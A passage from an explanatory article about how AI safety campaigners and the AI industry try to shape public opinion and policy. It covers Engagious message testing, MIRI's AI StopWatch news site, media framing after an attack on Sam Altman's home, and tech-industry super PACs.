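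The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random. It also doesn't report how many people took part, and it had changed other parts of the script, such as dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves. Still, the lesson for campaigners is plausible, and reporters could use it too. An account of what an AI system did gives sceptics something to examine, while a famous person's warning depends mostly on trust, and three-quarters of Americans don't trust the leaders of AI companies.

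Engagious also found that people supported all six policies it tested, including government testing of AI and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction to win support for rules that would reduce the risk. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them.

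In May 2026, part of MIRI's communications team launched AI StopWatch, a news site for people outside the field. It publishes two to five posts a day and a daily podcast. Mitch Howe, who helped start it, wants it to help his mother, his representative in Congress and journalists without industry contacts follow the subject. The site's tagline makes its slant clear by describing "a world racing to extinction". Howe doesn't give the site's budget or any measure of whether it has changed readers' minds.

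Howe has a rough record of how hard it is for campaigners to control the story. He and his colleagues collected about 3,400 articles, videos and other items over six months and used Anthropic's Claude to identify the assumptions behind each one, a method he calls crude. In April 2026, a man who regarded AI as an existential risk was suspected of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Afterwards, items that shared the concern about existential risk became slightly more common, but items that dismissed it as dangerous fearmongering or company hype soon outnumbered them.

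### What the industry has tried

Engagious also tested a hopeful script of the kind an AI company might use, and it did badly. People did not believe that AI would bring miraculous gains in health, food production and wealth, or that it would solve its own energy problem. They also rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This is limited evidence about real advertising, because Engagious wanted a message in favour of safety rules and had less reason to make the opposing script persuasive. OpenAI's grants to local newsrooms may do more for the company's reputation than such promises, though nobody appears to have measured that.

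Technology interests have also set up several super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Trippenbach and colleagues say these groups aim to elect legislators inclined to avoid regulating AI, and compare the groups' efforts with the cryptocurrency industry's successful political campaign. A super PAC can help a candidate win without changing voters' opinions of AI, so polls about AI are a poor measure of its effect.

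This gives the industry an advantage. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that organised interests and institutions largely decide policy on subjects the public doesn't consider important. Companies that oppose regulation therefore don't have to make people like AI, as long as voters care more about other things. Safety groups have to make AI a higher priority for voters, and none of the message experiments has shown that an article, a video or a talk can do that.
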